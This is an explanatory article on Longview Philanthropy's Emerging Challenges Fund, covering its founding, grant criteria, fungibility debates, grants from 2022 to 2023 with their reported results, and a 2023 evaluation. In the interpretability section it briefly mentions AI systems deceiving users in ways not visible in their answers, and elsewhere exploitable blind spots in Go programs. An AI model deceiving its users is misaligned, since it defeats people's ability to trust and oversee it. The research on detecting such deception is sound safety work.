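# Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund and its grant reports, 2022–2026

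## Why the fund was created in 2022 and how it was meant to work

The Emerging Challenges Fund was a public charitable fund that let any donor support work on risks from advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund and changed its name in November 2023. It closed to new donations in 2026, and its managers planned a final round of grants for late that year. When Longview Philanthropy published the closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, more than 2,000 donors had donated and the fund had granted more than $3.5 million.

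The fund's first name came from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Most people who donate for this reason give to prevent catastrophes, since a bad enough pandemic or war could cut humanity's future short. The fund therefore also suited donors who wanted to prevent such disasters for the sake of people alive today.

### The two partners

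Longview Philanthropy, which says Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018, advises major donors on where to give. According to Giving What We Can's profile *Longview Philanthropy*, it charges them nothing, and most of its grantmaking concerns AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy. It runs both public funds and private ones for large donors. Only those donors see the private funds' reports, so Longview can use these funds for projects that are confidential, risky or very large.

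Giving What We Can promotes effective giving by inviting people to pledge part of their income, recommending charities and funds, and running a website through which they can donate. EA Funds, a group of four grantmaking funds, used to run the donation platform. In a restructuring that began in late 2021, it handed the platform to Giving What We Can and kept the grantmaking, as Giving What We Can (2022) explained in May 2022.

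Giving What We Can initiated the fund. In *Evaluation report*, its researcher Michael Townsend (2023) recalled that the organisation saw a need for an option for donors who wanted to support larger, more easily understood projects. It asked Longview to choose the grants because of its reputation among people who work on effective giving, and because Longview shared the aim. Giving What We Can took the donations and wrote the public text, including the launch announcement and the first grant reports. Longview took over the reports in late 2023.

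Others had wanted a similar fund for a while. In December 2020 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, one of EA Funds' four funds, held a public question session, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020). Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, said there that many of that fund's grants were speculative and hard for outsiders to follow, and that donors wanted an alternative whose grants they could understand without specialist knowledge. EA Funds considered setting one up but, as Townsend understood it, lacked the staff time.

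The fund launched on 11 August 2022, five days before the American release of *What We Owe The Future*, a book on longtermism by William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Dhaliwal and Harris (2022) expected the book to help make longtermism much more mainstream. They thought that changing careers would be the best step for many newly persuaded readers, but that donating would be easier for most people. MacAskill's website for the book promised all of the book's proceeds to the fund.

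### Scope, criteria and promises

The fund would support work that reduced existential and catastrophic risks, such as those from misaligned AI, pandemics and nuclear war. It would also support work that promoted, improved or put into practice longtermist ideas. Within that scope it looked for organisations that met one or both of two criteria:

- a compelling and transparent case for their cost-effectiveness, which most donors interested in longtermism would understand;
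- a likely benefit from having many donors instead of one large one, as with a group that promotes longtermist ideas to the public.

An "and/or" joined the two criteria, so as written, a project that wasn't legible could qualify if it had a particular use for money from a broad base of donors. But in the discussion that followed, Townsend treated legibility as a requirement.

Townsend and colleagues named four likely recipients, all established organisations with a public profile. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studies how to prevent and respond to health crises, including pandemics. The Council on Strategic Risks works on nuclear systems and policies that could cause a conflict to escalate, such as nuclear-armed cruise missiles. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence does research towards provably safe AI systems, and the Centre for the Governance of AI does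 research on AI policy.

Neither criterion measures how much good a grant does. Longview judged that through its ordinary work for its major donors. According to the first grant report, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), Longview looked for the most cost-effective opportunities it could find anywhere in its field, then picked the ones that suited the fund. The fund had no research programme of its own and, at the start, little need for one.

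Longview promised donors that the fund would make grants about once a quarter and explain each in terms that people with varying background knowledge could follow. But two days after the launch Townsend promised reports "each quarter when we disburse funds (likely bi-annually)", and by December the plan was a report about every six months. Organisations could not apply for grants, so a group that Longview and its contacts did not know had no way to put itself forward. Townsend said that the fund would review this within its first year.

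Townsend and colleagues wrote that in the best case the fund could follow a path similar to that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that by then moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had drawn on more than 100,000 donors. Giving What We Can's *August Newsletter 2022* reported that GiveWell had raised a record $595 million in 2021. That is about 170 times what the fund had granted by the time it announced its closure.

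### Would the money change anything?

Longview and Giving What We Can were entering a field that already had big funders, above all the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy. This raised the problem of fungibility. A donation is fungible when it leads another funder to give less to the same recipient. Its real effect then depends on what that funder does with the money saved.

In an invented example, a biosecurity institute needs $1 million for the coming year, and a foundation intends to pay all of it. The fund then grants the institute $100,000. The foundation cuts its own grant to $900,000 and spends the other $100,000 on its next project, say a training course for AI researchers. The institute has the same budget it would have had without the fund. The fund's donors, who have read a report about biosecurity, have in effect paid for the AI course. If the foundation had cut its grant by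 only $60,000, the institute would have gained $40,000 and the course $60,000.

In 2020, Vollmer already expected a legible fund to overlap heavily with Open Philanthropy's giving. One participant in the question session worried that such a fund could easily become disingenuous if its money merely replaced Open Philanthropy's. The answer was that the fund could tell donors this. Townsend and colleagues did tell donors that, in many cases, major funders would respond to a grant by giving less to the recipient. They gave five reasons for not considering this a serious objection.

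Their main reason was that the freed money would still do good. If Open Philanthropy saves $100,000 on one institute, it can spend that money on another project that addresses similar risks. This reasoning holds only for donors who are content to let Open Philanthropy, or Longview's other clients, decide where the money ends up, and Townsend and colleagues said that people with different values might not want to give. The fund's own page, Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, later advised donors to look through Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants to see whether they agreed with them. It added that many of Longview's recommendations were not public, which made them harder to check in the same way.

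They also argued that there was more good work than money to pay for it. The FTX Future Fund, a new grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had accepted only 4 per cent of the applications in its 2022 round. With more money, funders could lower their bar and pay for projects they were turning down. An acceptance rate does not show how many of the rejected projects deserved support. Here too, the donor has to trust the other funders, who would choose the extra projects.

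Coordination was a more mixed case. Townsend and colleagues expected many grantees to prefer a large pool of individual donors to a single foundation. Ideally, they thought, individuals would fund these organisations while foundations turned to niche areas that suited them better. Such support may make a grantee more independent or improve its public standing even if its total budget stays the same, and a donor can value that whatever the foundation does with the money it saves. But only donors who approve of the niches have reason to value foundations moving into them.

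Another reply was that if the fund grew, it could afford its own research and find projects that nobody else would have funded. This argument did not require shared values, but it was a forecast that depended on donations growing.

The last reply was that funds let individuals coordinate their giving through expert grantmakers. That is a reason to give to a fund instead of picking charities alone, but it doesn't address fungibility, because a fund's grant can displace a foundation's as easily as an individual's donation can. *Why Giving What We Can recommends using expert-led charitable funds* (Townsend and Hoeijmakers, 2022) gave a fuller version of the argument that November, which was that a fund manager can learn how much an organisation needs, pay when it needs the money, and monitor the results.

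Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that this settled the matter. He wrote that a donor needs to find only one good charity, so the case for funds depends on funds being easier to judge than charities. He preferred donor lotteries, in which donors pool their money and a randomly drawn winner decides where all of it goes, which gives the winner good reason to spend time on research. Townsend accepted the argument in theory but thought funds were the better default for Giving What We Can's audience, many of whom arrived knowing nothing about effective altruism, the movement for using evidence to do the most good.

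### Would the best grants be too hard to explain?

The obvious comparison was the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small and medium grants to individuals and young organisations, often to early-career researchers. Its managers deliberately did not select for grants that the general public would understand. Townsend and colleagues praised it as an option for donors who knew the field well. Others found it opaque, and the new fund was meant for donors with that sort of complaint. John Bridge, a donor who had cut back his giving to EA Funds, complained in reply to Townsend and Hoeijmakers that the Long-Term Future Fund never stated its theory of change, the steps by which its grants were supposed to help, and called it a "black box".

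Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, commented under the launch announcement that a preference for legible grants might help longtermist giving grow but would exclude some opportunities. His intuition was that the best ones might fall below the bar for legibility.

A commenter posting as Linch replied that the drawback was smaller than it looked, because a skilled grantmaker who found an excellent but illegible project could pass it to another funder. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, who had taken part in some of the decisions that led to the launch, agreed that both kinds of fund were worth having. He thought good illegible projects could already seek funding from the Long-Term Future Fund or through a programme in which FTX's grantmakers let other people distribute some of the money.

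Townsend partly agreed with Sempere. He wrote that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might well be more cost-effective than a typical grant from the new fund, though it was hard to say before the new fund had made any. (By November 2023, having studied both funds, he no longer thought so.) But he treated cost-effectiveness per dollar as a separate question from how much good work there was to fund. After looking through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, he thought a significant share of longtermist money already went to work legible enough for the new fund, so it would not run short of candidates. He added that some organisations would rather take money from a broadly supported and transparent source, and Parikh and a reviewer at Open Philanthropy agreed. Linch found this the most exciting part of the plan.

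Referral helps projects that are hard to explain, but it does less for the fund's donors, whose money still goes to projects that are easy to explain. Donors may still support the harder-to-explain work indirectly, because if the fund pays for the easy-to-explain work, Open Philanthropy has more money left for the rest. Townsend expected this shift, with individuals paying for a larger share of the work that is easy to explain. The fund's published reasons cover its own grant, but some of the donation's effect then depends on another funder's choice, which the fund had not promised to explain. The more a grant freed up another funder's money, the less a donor could learn from the grant's report about what the donation had achieved.

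Sempere also questioned the managers' expertise. The announcement promised expert grantmakers, but none of the managers seemed to him to have much background in AI or biosecurity, and AI grants in particular could be "gnarly to evaluate". Townsend replied that everyone at Longview would contribute, and that outside the managers' own areas the fund would draw heavily on people with relevant expertise, including the work of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. This was a reasonable approach for a small team, but it meant that donors who distrusted those funders' views on AI could not count on the fund for an independent judgement.

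Longview had itself received $15 million from the FTX Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Longview Philanthropy*. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, before the Emerging Challenges Fund had made any grants. The Future Fund stopped work, and many projects that had counted on its money looked for other donors. The collapse removed one of the two funders in Parikh's argument about illegible projects, but it also made the claim that good work was going unfunded much easier to believe.

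## The grants of 2022 and 2023, the reasons given and the results reported

The fund announced its first four grants in December 2022, the month after FTX collapsed. By then 295 donors had contributed a little over $175,000. Longview recommended paying out $175,000, with $70,000 going to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, $60,000 to SecureBio, $30,000 to Rethink Priorities and $15,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks. Giving What We Can briefly published the report with the wrong amounts before correcting them.

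The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and the Council on Strategic Risks were both on the list of likely recipients when the fund launched. SecureBio works on defences against the worst pandemics, such as ways to prevent the misuse of DNA synthesis and detect new pathogens early. Its leader, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, invented gene drives based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The grant to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, went to its General Longtermism Team (later renamed the Existential Security Team), which studied questions such as whether to invest in new longtermist causes.

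### Why the fund spread its money

Giving What We Can explained that even expert grantmakers were very unsure which major risk the next dollar would reduce most cost-effectively. The fund therefore supported work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, in proportions meant to reflect how it might divide its money in future. If one cause consistently offered better opportunities, the fund would probably give more to that cause and become less varied.

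Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to divide $175,000 four ways. Investors diversify because a large loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps, but Longview describes itself on its *Grantmaking* page as risk-neutral. This means it tries to do the most good on average and accepts that some grants will fail. A risk-neutral grantmaker who can't tell which of three causes is best can expect to do as much good by picking one as by splitting the money. Splitting helps when a cause runs short of good projects, but $175,000 was probably too little to exhaust the good projects in any of these fields.

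Giving What We Can's other argument suited the fund better. The organisation argued that a mixed set of grants introduced donors to several ways of reducing risk and gave them an idea of what their later donations would pay for.

The fund's $15,000 grant to the Council on Strategic Risks was less than 1 per cent of the $1.6 million that Longview Philanthropy separately granted the same organisation. The larger grant was mainly for policies that would make a conflict less likely to escalate into nuclear war. Longview gave three reasons for it: the council's focus on the most extreme nuclear risks, its concrete policy proposals and its contacts in the national security world. The fund's report gave the same reasons for the $15,000. Reusing an investigation was efficient and was how the fund was meant to work, but it's hard to see what the smaller grant made possible that the larger one did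 not.

### The larger rounds of 2023

In August 2023 Giving What We Can announced five more grants, worth $562,000. The number of donors had doubled to 598, and they had given more than $750,000 since the launch. The fund had now committed $737,000 and was keeping almost nothing in reserve.

The largest grant, $220,000, went to ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center and later became METR. Two Harvard professors received $110,000 for research on the inner workings of AI systems. The biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) received $100,000, the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics $80,000 and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace $52,000.

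Nuclear work received about 9 per cent of the money in both rounds, and biosecurity about a third. AI's share rose from 40 to 59 per cent, roughly replacing the 17 per cent that had gone to Rethink Priorities in the first round.

Giving What We Can apologised that the August report was two months late, partly because of delays in paying the grants. In a footnote, it said it should not have promised payment in January in the December report, because the fund was then still carrying out due diligence on the grantees and drawing up grant agreements, and did not fully control how long these would take. It published the August report after all five grants had passed due diligence, while the parties were still signing the final agreements.

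Longview published the next report itself in December 2023, according to a copy of its fund page on Granted AI, a grant directory. Three further grants, totaling $170,000, probably belong to that round. They went to FAR.AI, which does AI safety research, to Blueprint Biosecurity, and to a joint project of Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute. The August report includes none of them, but Longview listed all three among its 2023 grants when it announced its report for 2024. In May 2024, they were still missing from what Giving What We Can called the full list of the fund's grants.

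The fund made twelve grants in 2022 and 2023, worth $907,000 in total. The table lists the reasons for each grant beside the result reported in Longview's 2024 announcement, which has one line on each grant and refers readers to the full report for more.

| Recipient | Amount | Reason given for the grant | Result in the 2024 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2022** | | | |
| Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence | $70,000 | Record of training alignment researchers and building the academic field | None listed |
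| SecureBio | $60,000 | Focus on the most extreme biological risks; record of developing promising approaches | None listed |
| Rethink Priorities | $30,000 | Record of research useful for decisions; promising plans | None listed |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $15,000 | Focus on extreme nuclear risks; concrete proposals; strong contacts | None listed |
| **August 2023** | | | |
| ARC Evals (now METR) | $220,000 | Strong plan for contributing to AI governance; promising early progress | "Automated AI evaluations" |
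| Harvard University | $110,000 | Excellent reviews of the researchers' earlier work | "Investigated LLMs' beliefs and guardrails" |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $100,000 | Probably its most promising biosecurity work without other funding; record with similar projects | "Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention" |
| Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | $80,000 | A post that would make all of the centre's work more effective; pressing need | "Supplemented research funding for GCBRs" |
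| Carnegie Endowment | $52,000 | Direct relevance to extreme nuclear risks; analysis that policymakers take seriously | "Revealed escalation risks are highly uncertain" |
| **Later in 2023** | | | |
| FAR.AI | $100,000 | Not stated in the announcement | "Found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI" |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | $50,000 | To learn how well far-UVC light limits infection and how safe it is | "Catalysed Project AIR, a plan for Far-UVC" |
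| Brown University and Oregon Research Institute | $20,000 | Not stated in the announcement | "Protected nuclear decisions from bias" |

### What kind of reasons these were

For each of the first nine grants, Giving What We Can described the grantee and printed a short comment from Longview. Seven of the nine comments rely at least partly on the grantee's past work. Past work is sensible evidence, since nobody can know in advance what a research project will find. But it is evidence of competence, and a competent team can still work on something that does little to reduce a risk.

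The fund had promised to support organisations with a transparent case for their cost-effectiveness, but neither report gives even a rough estimate of cost-effectiveness for any grant. The reports also don't explain why any of the nine organisations would benefit from having many donors instead of one, which was the fund's other criterion. Townsend later found that the public reports also left out the arguments against each grant, although Longview had usually considered them in private.

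For at least some grants, the reports were more informative about what would happen without the money. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, which studies how infectious diseases spread, told Longview that it had trouble paying for administrative staff. Its main funders, the American government and large foundations, generally restricted their money to direct research. The fund's $80,000 went towards the salary of the center's director of research and administration, Laurie Coe. In such a case, a flexible grant can be worth more than its size suggests, because it lets researchers make better use of money they already have.

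The NTI grant rested on a similar claim. SoGive, an organisation that analyses charities, had recently published a post about NTI's financial reserves, so a donor might reasonably have asked why NTI needed another $100,000. Giving What We Can said in a footnote that NTI could spend the grant on only one project, which was unlikely to go ahead otherwise. SoGive's post was therefore not directly relevant, and the fund took no view on whether it was right.

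The restriction alone does not answer the objection, because if NTI would have paid for the project from its reserves, the grant would have left it with $100,000 more to spend elsewhere. The argument therefore depends on the claim that NTI would not have paid. That may well have been right, since organisations often leave worthwhile projects undone while holding reserves, but the report gave no evidence for it, so donors had to rely on Longview's judgement.

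### The AI grants and what came of them

A grant can produce a paper, a test or a workshop without affecting the risk that prompted it. Effects on the risk of a catastrophe are very hard to observe, because success means that something doesn't happen. But there are intermediate signs, such as a company delaying a release after a test or a government changing its policy. Longview says it checks in regularly with grantees and asks whether the grant has made the world better, how it compares with expectations and whether Longview would make it again. The one-line results in the 2024 announcement don't include the answers.

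ARC Evals had the clearest theory of change. Before a company released a powerful new AI system, someone would test whether it was capable of potentially catastrophic activities. If it was, the company would have to give strong guarantees that the system would not carry them out. ARC Evals worked mainly on the testing, and had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for certain dangerous capabilities before their release. Most of the fund's money was to go towards staff, and some might go towards computing.

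"Automated AI evaluations", the result Longview reported, belongs to the testing half of this plan. Automation matters because a test that needs less human labour is easier to repeat on each new model. But a test reduces risk only if a bad result changes what a developer does, and Longview's line gives no example of that. In 2023 the group needed millions of dollars over 18 months, so the fund's $220,000 was a small part of the total. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million for its work from a collaborative funding initiative. This was about 77 times the fund's grant and came 14 months after it.

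The Harvard grant paid for more basic research. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas study interpretability, which means examining the inside of an AI system to work out why it produces the results it does. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* cited two results from that period to explain why this is difficult. A single neuron, a basic unit of the network, commonly represented several concepts, and OpenAI found reasonably clear explanations for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model.

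Wattenberg and Viégas looked for larger structures, which they called models of the world. A network that plays the board game Othello, for example, may keep an internal record of which pieces are on which squares. If researchers can find that record, they can study how the network uses it to choose a move. The two professors hoped eventually to build a dashboard that would display how an AI system represented its user and itself. Developers might then notice deception that was not visible in the system's answers. Giving What We Can called the plan very ambitious and said its feasibility remained to be seen.

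Most of the $110,000 was to pay for a computing cluster and for graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Longview had asked other researchers about the quality of the two professors' work and had met the professors to discuss their plans. It reported that they had investigated the "beliefs and guardrails" of large language models. That work fits the dashboard's aim, but the reported result includes no findings and doesn't show whether the dashboard was any closer to completion.

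In January 2024, five months after the fund announced its grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for research led by the same professors. The grant record *Harvard University*, published by Open Philanthropy's partner foundation Good Ventures, describes a study of how far language models had developed internal models of their users and themselves. The later grant supports Longview's judgement that the work was promising. It also suggests that the work would have been funded without Longview's fund, in which case the fund's donors mainly helped it start sooner.

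The timing makes it harder to say what the grant to FAR.AI achieved. The organisation's *2024 Year in Review* describes its 2023 discovery that human amateurs could beat supposedly superhuman programs at the board game Go by exploiting a blind spot that human players don't have. In 2024 FAR.AI tried to remove the weakness with different network designs and adversarial training, in which a system practises against the attacks that defeat it.

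The discovery mattered beyond Go because it showed that a system with excellent average performance could still have a serious failure that an opponent could trigger on purpose. It is also the most definite result among the three AI grants, though finding a vulnerability is only a first step towards a safer system. The $100,000 grant was not among those announced in August 2023, so the fund's money may have arrived after much of the original work was done. It could more easily have supported the repairs.

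### The biosecurity and nuclear grants

Blueprint Biosecurity received $50,000 to commission research on how much far-UVC light reduces transmission and how safe it is. Far-UVC is a kind of ultraviolet light that can inactivate pathogens in the air and appears to be safe for people. Longview later reported that the grant had "catalysed" Project AIR (Airborne Infection Resilience), a plan for the technology.

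This grant has the best-documented later work. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a 266-page draft report on research priorities that Blueprint Biosecurity had spent two years preparing. The University of Nebraska Medical Center announced that one of its professors had won part of about $1 million in Blueprint awards for tests with human aerosols, the tiny particles that people breathe out. The field had moved from setting research priorities to funding some of the studies. But the forum post described data on safety and effectiveness in real buildings as still pending, so far-UVC had not yet been shown to slow an outbreak. Other funders had also contributed, so it is difficult to check what this grant "catalysed".

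The $100,000 NTI project was planned as a workshop at which experts would recommend ways to discourage states from developing biological weapons. It reportedly "shaped" the Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty that bans such weapons, which would be an effect on policy well beyond that modest plan. "Shaped" could mean that governments changed how the treaty works, or only that diplomats discussed the recommendations.

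Longview reported that its grant to the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics had "supplemented" funding for research on global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs). This restates that the money was given without reporting any results. It also fits poorly with the original reason for the grant, that the centre could find money for research but not for administration. It would have been more useful to report whether funding Coe's post helped the scientists produce more or spend less time on paperwork.

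The grant to Carnegie covered part of a project on how a crisis could escalate into nuclear war. James Acton and Jamie Kwong planned to bring experts together to estimate the likelihood of different paths to war and identify policies that might block them. They would then publish recommendations and take them to decision makers. According to Giving What We Can's *Grant to the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment*, the workshops would run over 15 months, probably from January 2024.

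On that schedule they would have continued into 2025, so the result in the 2024 announcement, that the risks of escalation are "highly uncertain", was probably an interim one. The finding is believable, and it could help if officials had been planning around one favoured scenario. It leaves open which policies to adopt, the question that bore most directly on risk.

Longview reported that its smallest grant of 2023, $20,000 for a project at Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute, had "protected nuclear decisions from bias". This is one of the boldest results reported. The project seems more likely to have produced a study of bias or a method for reducing it. Taken literally, the claim means that people who make decisions about nuclear weapons now make them better, which would be a remarkable result for a grant of this size.

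Longview marked five of the eight grants, including those to METR and Harvard, to show that its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or one of its partners had also contributed money. Those five account for $452,000 of the $732,000 granted in 2023. So even if a project succeeded, the fund's donors could usually claim only part of the credit.

### No updates on the first four grants

In December 2022, one of the fund's donors commented under the first report to thank Giving What We Can for its openness. The donor hoped to see more detailed reasoning for future grants and, the following year, an account of what the grants had achieved. The August 2023 report contained no results from the first round. Longview's 2024 announcement gave updates only on the 2023 grants. In describing the next year's report, Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* mentions only the fund as a whole and the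 grants made from 2025 donations.

Some of these grants would have been fairly easy to follow up. SecureBio's $60,000 was to help pay for research scientists, a trial of air sanitisation and a new policy unit, and Longview could have told donors whether the trial took place and what it found. SecureBio later received far larger grants, including $4 million for general costs and another $3.43 million, both listed in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. These show that a major funder valued the organisation, but not what happened to the trial.

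## What Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation found

In November 2023 Giving What We Can published Townsend's evaluation of the fund. The fund's public reports showed which grants Longview had chosen but very little about how it had chosen them. Longview let Townsend see more of that process by giving Townsend access to some of its private files.

### The question and the evidence

Giving What We Can had previously based its recommendations on evaluators and grantmakers it trusted, but now wanted to examine them itself. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes a first round covering two evaluators in each of three cause areas. Longview was a candidate partly because six of the 16 fundraising organisations surveyed said they would consider relying on it if a review turned out well.

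Townsend wanted to know whether donors who hoped to reduce global catastrophic risks as much as possible should choose the Emerging Challenges Fund over alternatives such as the Long-Term Future Fund. The answer would also guide Giving What We Can's own new Risks and Resilience Fund, which passes donations for this cause on to funds that the organisation has evaluated. Because the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants often freed up other funders' money, Townsend also looked at the rest of Longview's grantmaking.

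Townsend could read almost all of Longview's internal case for several of the fund's grants. For the others, Longview shared only what it had written for donors, which generally left out some of what it had considered. Townsend also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other past grants or investigations, along with Longview's process document, its questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of its advisers.

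Giving What We Can spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence. Neither Townsend nor Sjir Hoeijmakers, who contributed heavily, had deep expertise across the field. Three outsiders commented on a draft. Two of them worked for Founders Pledge, which runs its own catastrophic-risk fund and so had little reason to be lenient towards Longview's.

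### Judging a fund it had helped to create

Giving What We Can had started the fund, picked its manager and written its reports. Giving What We Can and Longview were also projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

Partway through the evaluation, Giving What We Can decided to stop handling the fund's communications, and Longview took full ownership. The fund got its new name in the handover, and Giving What We Can told past donors about the changes on 28 November. Townsend wrote that the grantmaking would not materially change. The fund's future was unsettled when the evaluation began, so it was unclear whether the evaluation covered the fund, Longview's grantmaking or Longview as a whole. Townsend called the delay in settling this a mistake.

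After the handover, Giving What We Can no longer had to defend its own current work when it judged the fund. But it recommended the fund partly because the fund's scope and structure suited a wide range of donors who wanted an understandable default option. Giving What We Can had pushed for the fund's creation for almost exactly that purpose, so the good fit was no surprise. Townsend pointed out the conflict and still counted the fit in the fund's favour. The findings about Longview's investigations are less open to this objection, because Longview had always been responsible for the research.

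### How Longview chose grants

According to Longview Philanthropy, its researchers and network of experts suggest projects for a longlist of possible grants. For the most promising ones, staff initially ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it depends on, how competent the key people are, why the grant might fail, whether it could do harm, and what would happen without it.

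In the second stage, staff resolve the open questions, settle the budget and make concrete predictions. Longview recommends the grant to its donors if at least two team members consider it exceptional. After receiving the money, the grantee agrees to answer follow-up questions. A renewal requires a new investigation.

According to Townsend, Longview's staff ranked projects roughly and informally and funded those at the top, while also considering whether to save the money or offer a project to another funder. Townsend thought this was better than deciding on each grant in isolation.

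Townsend was surprised by how large the adviser network was and how actively Longview used it. In many of the files, advisers had discussed the case for and against a particular grant. Sempere had worried in 2022 that the fund's managers lacked technical background, and Longview's consulting people who had it partly answers that concern. Townsend also found that the staff could generally discuss technical details with these advisers.

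Townsend saw only one case in which Longview had investigated a project thoroughly and then not funded it, and it's hard to judge how well a grantmaker filters projects without seeing what it turns down. Much of the fund's value also depended on coordination with major funders. Townsend saw many references to Longview agreeing on grant sizes and exchanging reasoning with them, but did not check any example in detail.

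### Two grants in detail

Townsend described two grants at length, without naming the recipients. The first came from the fund itself and went to a project that another funder had referred to Longview. There seemed to be good but confidential reasons for the fund in particular to pay for it.

Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the best-qualified people imaginable for the job. It also questioned the previous funder, who had technical expertise, and received very positive references for the people who would do the work. It considered what would happen without the grant, planned how to follow up on the grant, and made some of the funding conditional on the first year's performance.

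The evaluators looked for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found no significant ones. But they had no direct experience of the technical field, so they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. They could confirm that the reasoning was logical and fairly complete, but they probably would not have noticed if the advisers were wrong about the technology.

The second grant was several years old and came from Longview's wider grantmaking. The evaluators knew the grantee and could judge more for themselves. Longview had discussed possible conflicts of interest, reviewed the grantee's own impact evaluation in some depth and considered why the grantee might not repeat its past success. Longview's account of the people involved contained no negative points, which Townsend took as a sign that it was not fully even-handed.

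Several funders wanted to support this grantee. In such cases, each funder can hold back because it would prefer the others to pay, and the organisation may end up with too little money. Longview had calculated its contribution in a way meant to avoid this, but the calculation was redacted, so the evaluators could not tell whether it worked.

Longview had also forecast what the grantee would achieve in the following years. It later wrote two follow-up documents without comprehensively checking those forecasts. The evaluators checked the forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had performed at or above the level Longview expected.

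This is the evaluation's most direct evidence that Longview's judgement proved sound, but it covers only one grant. Longview practises what it calls hits-based giving, accepting many failures in the hope of a few very large successes, and such a strategy can be judged only on many grants together. The forecasts also concerned the grantee's own performance, not its effect on the risk of a catastrophe.

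### The criticisms and Longview's replies

Other files were less thorough. In at least one, Longview had barely discussed how large the grant should be. The amount of written reasoning also varied a lot, though Townsend could not tell whether Longview had investigated some grants less or just shared less about them. Larger grants mostly came with more reasoning, which is a sensible use of staff time.

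Forecasts were optional, so some investigations had none. Longview told the evaluators that by then it checked its forecasting record only for grants it renewed. This is a more serious weakness, because a grantmaker is more likely to renew grants that have gone well. Forecasts about disappointing projects would tend to go unchecked, even though Longview could learn the most from them. Longview now describes quantitative predictions as part of its written recommendations to philanthropists, so it may have become more consistent about making them.

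Longview also had no common metric for how much good a grant did and no fixed bar for funding projects. Several other evaluators, including the Long-Term Future Fund, had both. Longview replied that keeping a bar up to date takes a lot of work, because the right level depends on its reserves and the opportunities it expects later. It preferred to spend that time finding and assessing grants. It made few enough grants to compare them directly, and would reconsider if the number grew.

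Townsend was persuaded that this might be right for Longview, and it probably was for a fund that made twelve grants in its first two calendar years. But because the ranking is private and informal, outsiders cannot tell whether one year's top project would have been near the bottom in another.

A stated bar also lets evaluators test whether a fund meets it, which they could not have done for Longview's fund. In *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024) decided against recommending Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund, which aimed for grants at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Errors and poorly justified inputs in some of the fund's calculations left them unconvinced that it met this bar.

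The evaluation is much better evidence about Longview's process than about its cost-effectiveness. Townsend concluded that the grants seemed "plausibly highly cost-effective" based on the careful reasoning in the files and the quality of the advisers, but did not estimate how much the grants reduced risk per dollar.

### What the public reports left out

Some of the sharpest criticism was of Giving What We Can's own work. The public reports it wrote left out downsides that Longview had considered in almost every file the evaluators could see, and Townsend largely blamed Giving What We Can for the omission. The Long-Term Future Fund published less information overall, but what it published was more balanced.

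Longview Philanthropy says it gives the philanthropists it advises "the best case against each grant", along with its reasons for going ahead anyway. The fund's ordinary donors did not get these counterarguments, although the fund existed to give them a case they could understand. Townsend urged Longview to make its reports more even-handed. A reader of Giving What We Can's announcement suggested that if the investigations were so solid, the fund might be able to publish more of them without much extra work.

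### Why the money was split equally

Giving What We Can compared the fund with the Long-Term Future Fund and did not judge either to be better. Townsend thought Longview's fund had less room for improvement in its processes. The Long-Term Future Fund had received far more applications than before and struggled to keep up. Giving What We Can reported that the Long-Term Future Fund needed to respond faster and to record more and better reasoning for its grants.

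Longview's fund had better processes than the Long-Term Future Fund, but that wasn't enough to show that it did more good per dollar. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to pay for projects that nobody else would have funded, while Longview's fund was more likely to replace money from Open Philanthropy or Longview's other donors. In a hypothetical example, a careful fund picks a project worth 10 units of good per dollar, but a foundation would have paid for it anyway and spends the money it saves on something worth 6. A less careful fund picks a project worth 7 that would otherwise have had no money. The careful fund's donors add 6 units of good per dollar, while the other fund's donors add 7.

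If the foundation's next project had been worth 8, the result would have been reversed. Nobody had reliable figures of this kind. Townsend also noted that experts often disagree about whether a given grant does good at all.

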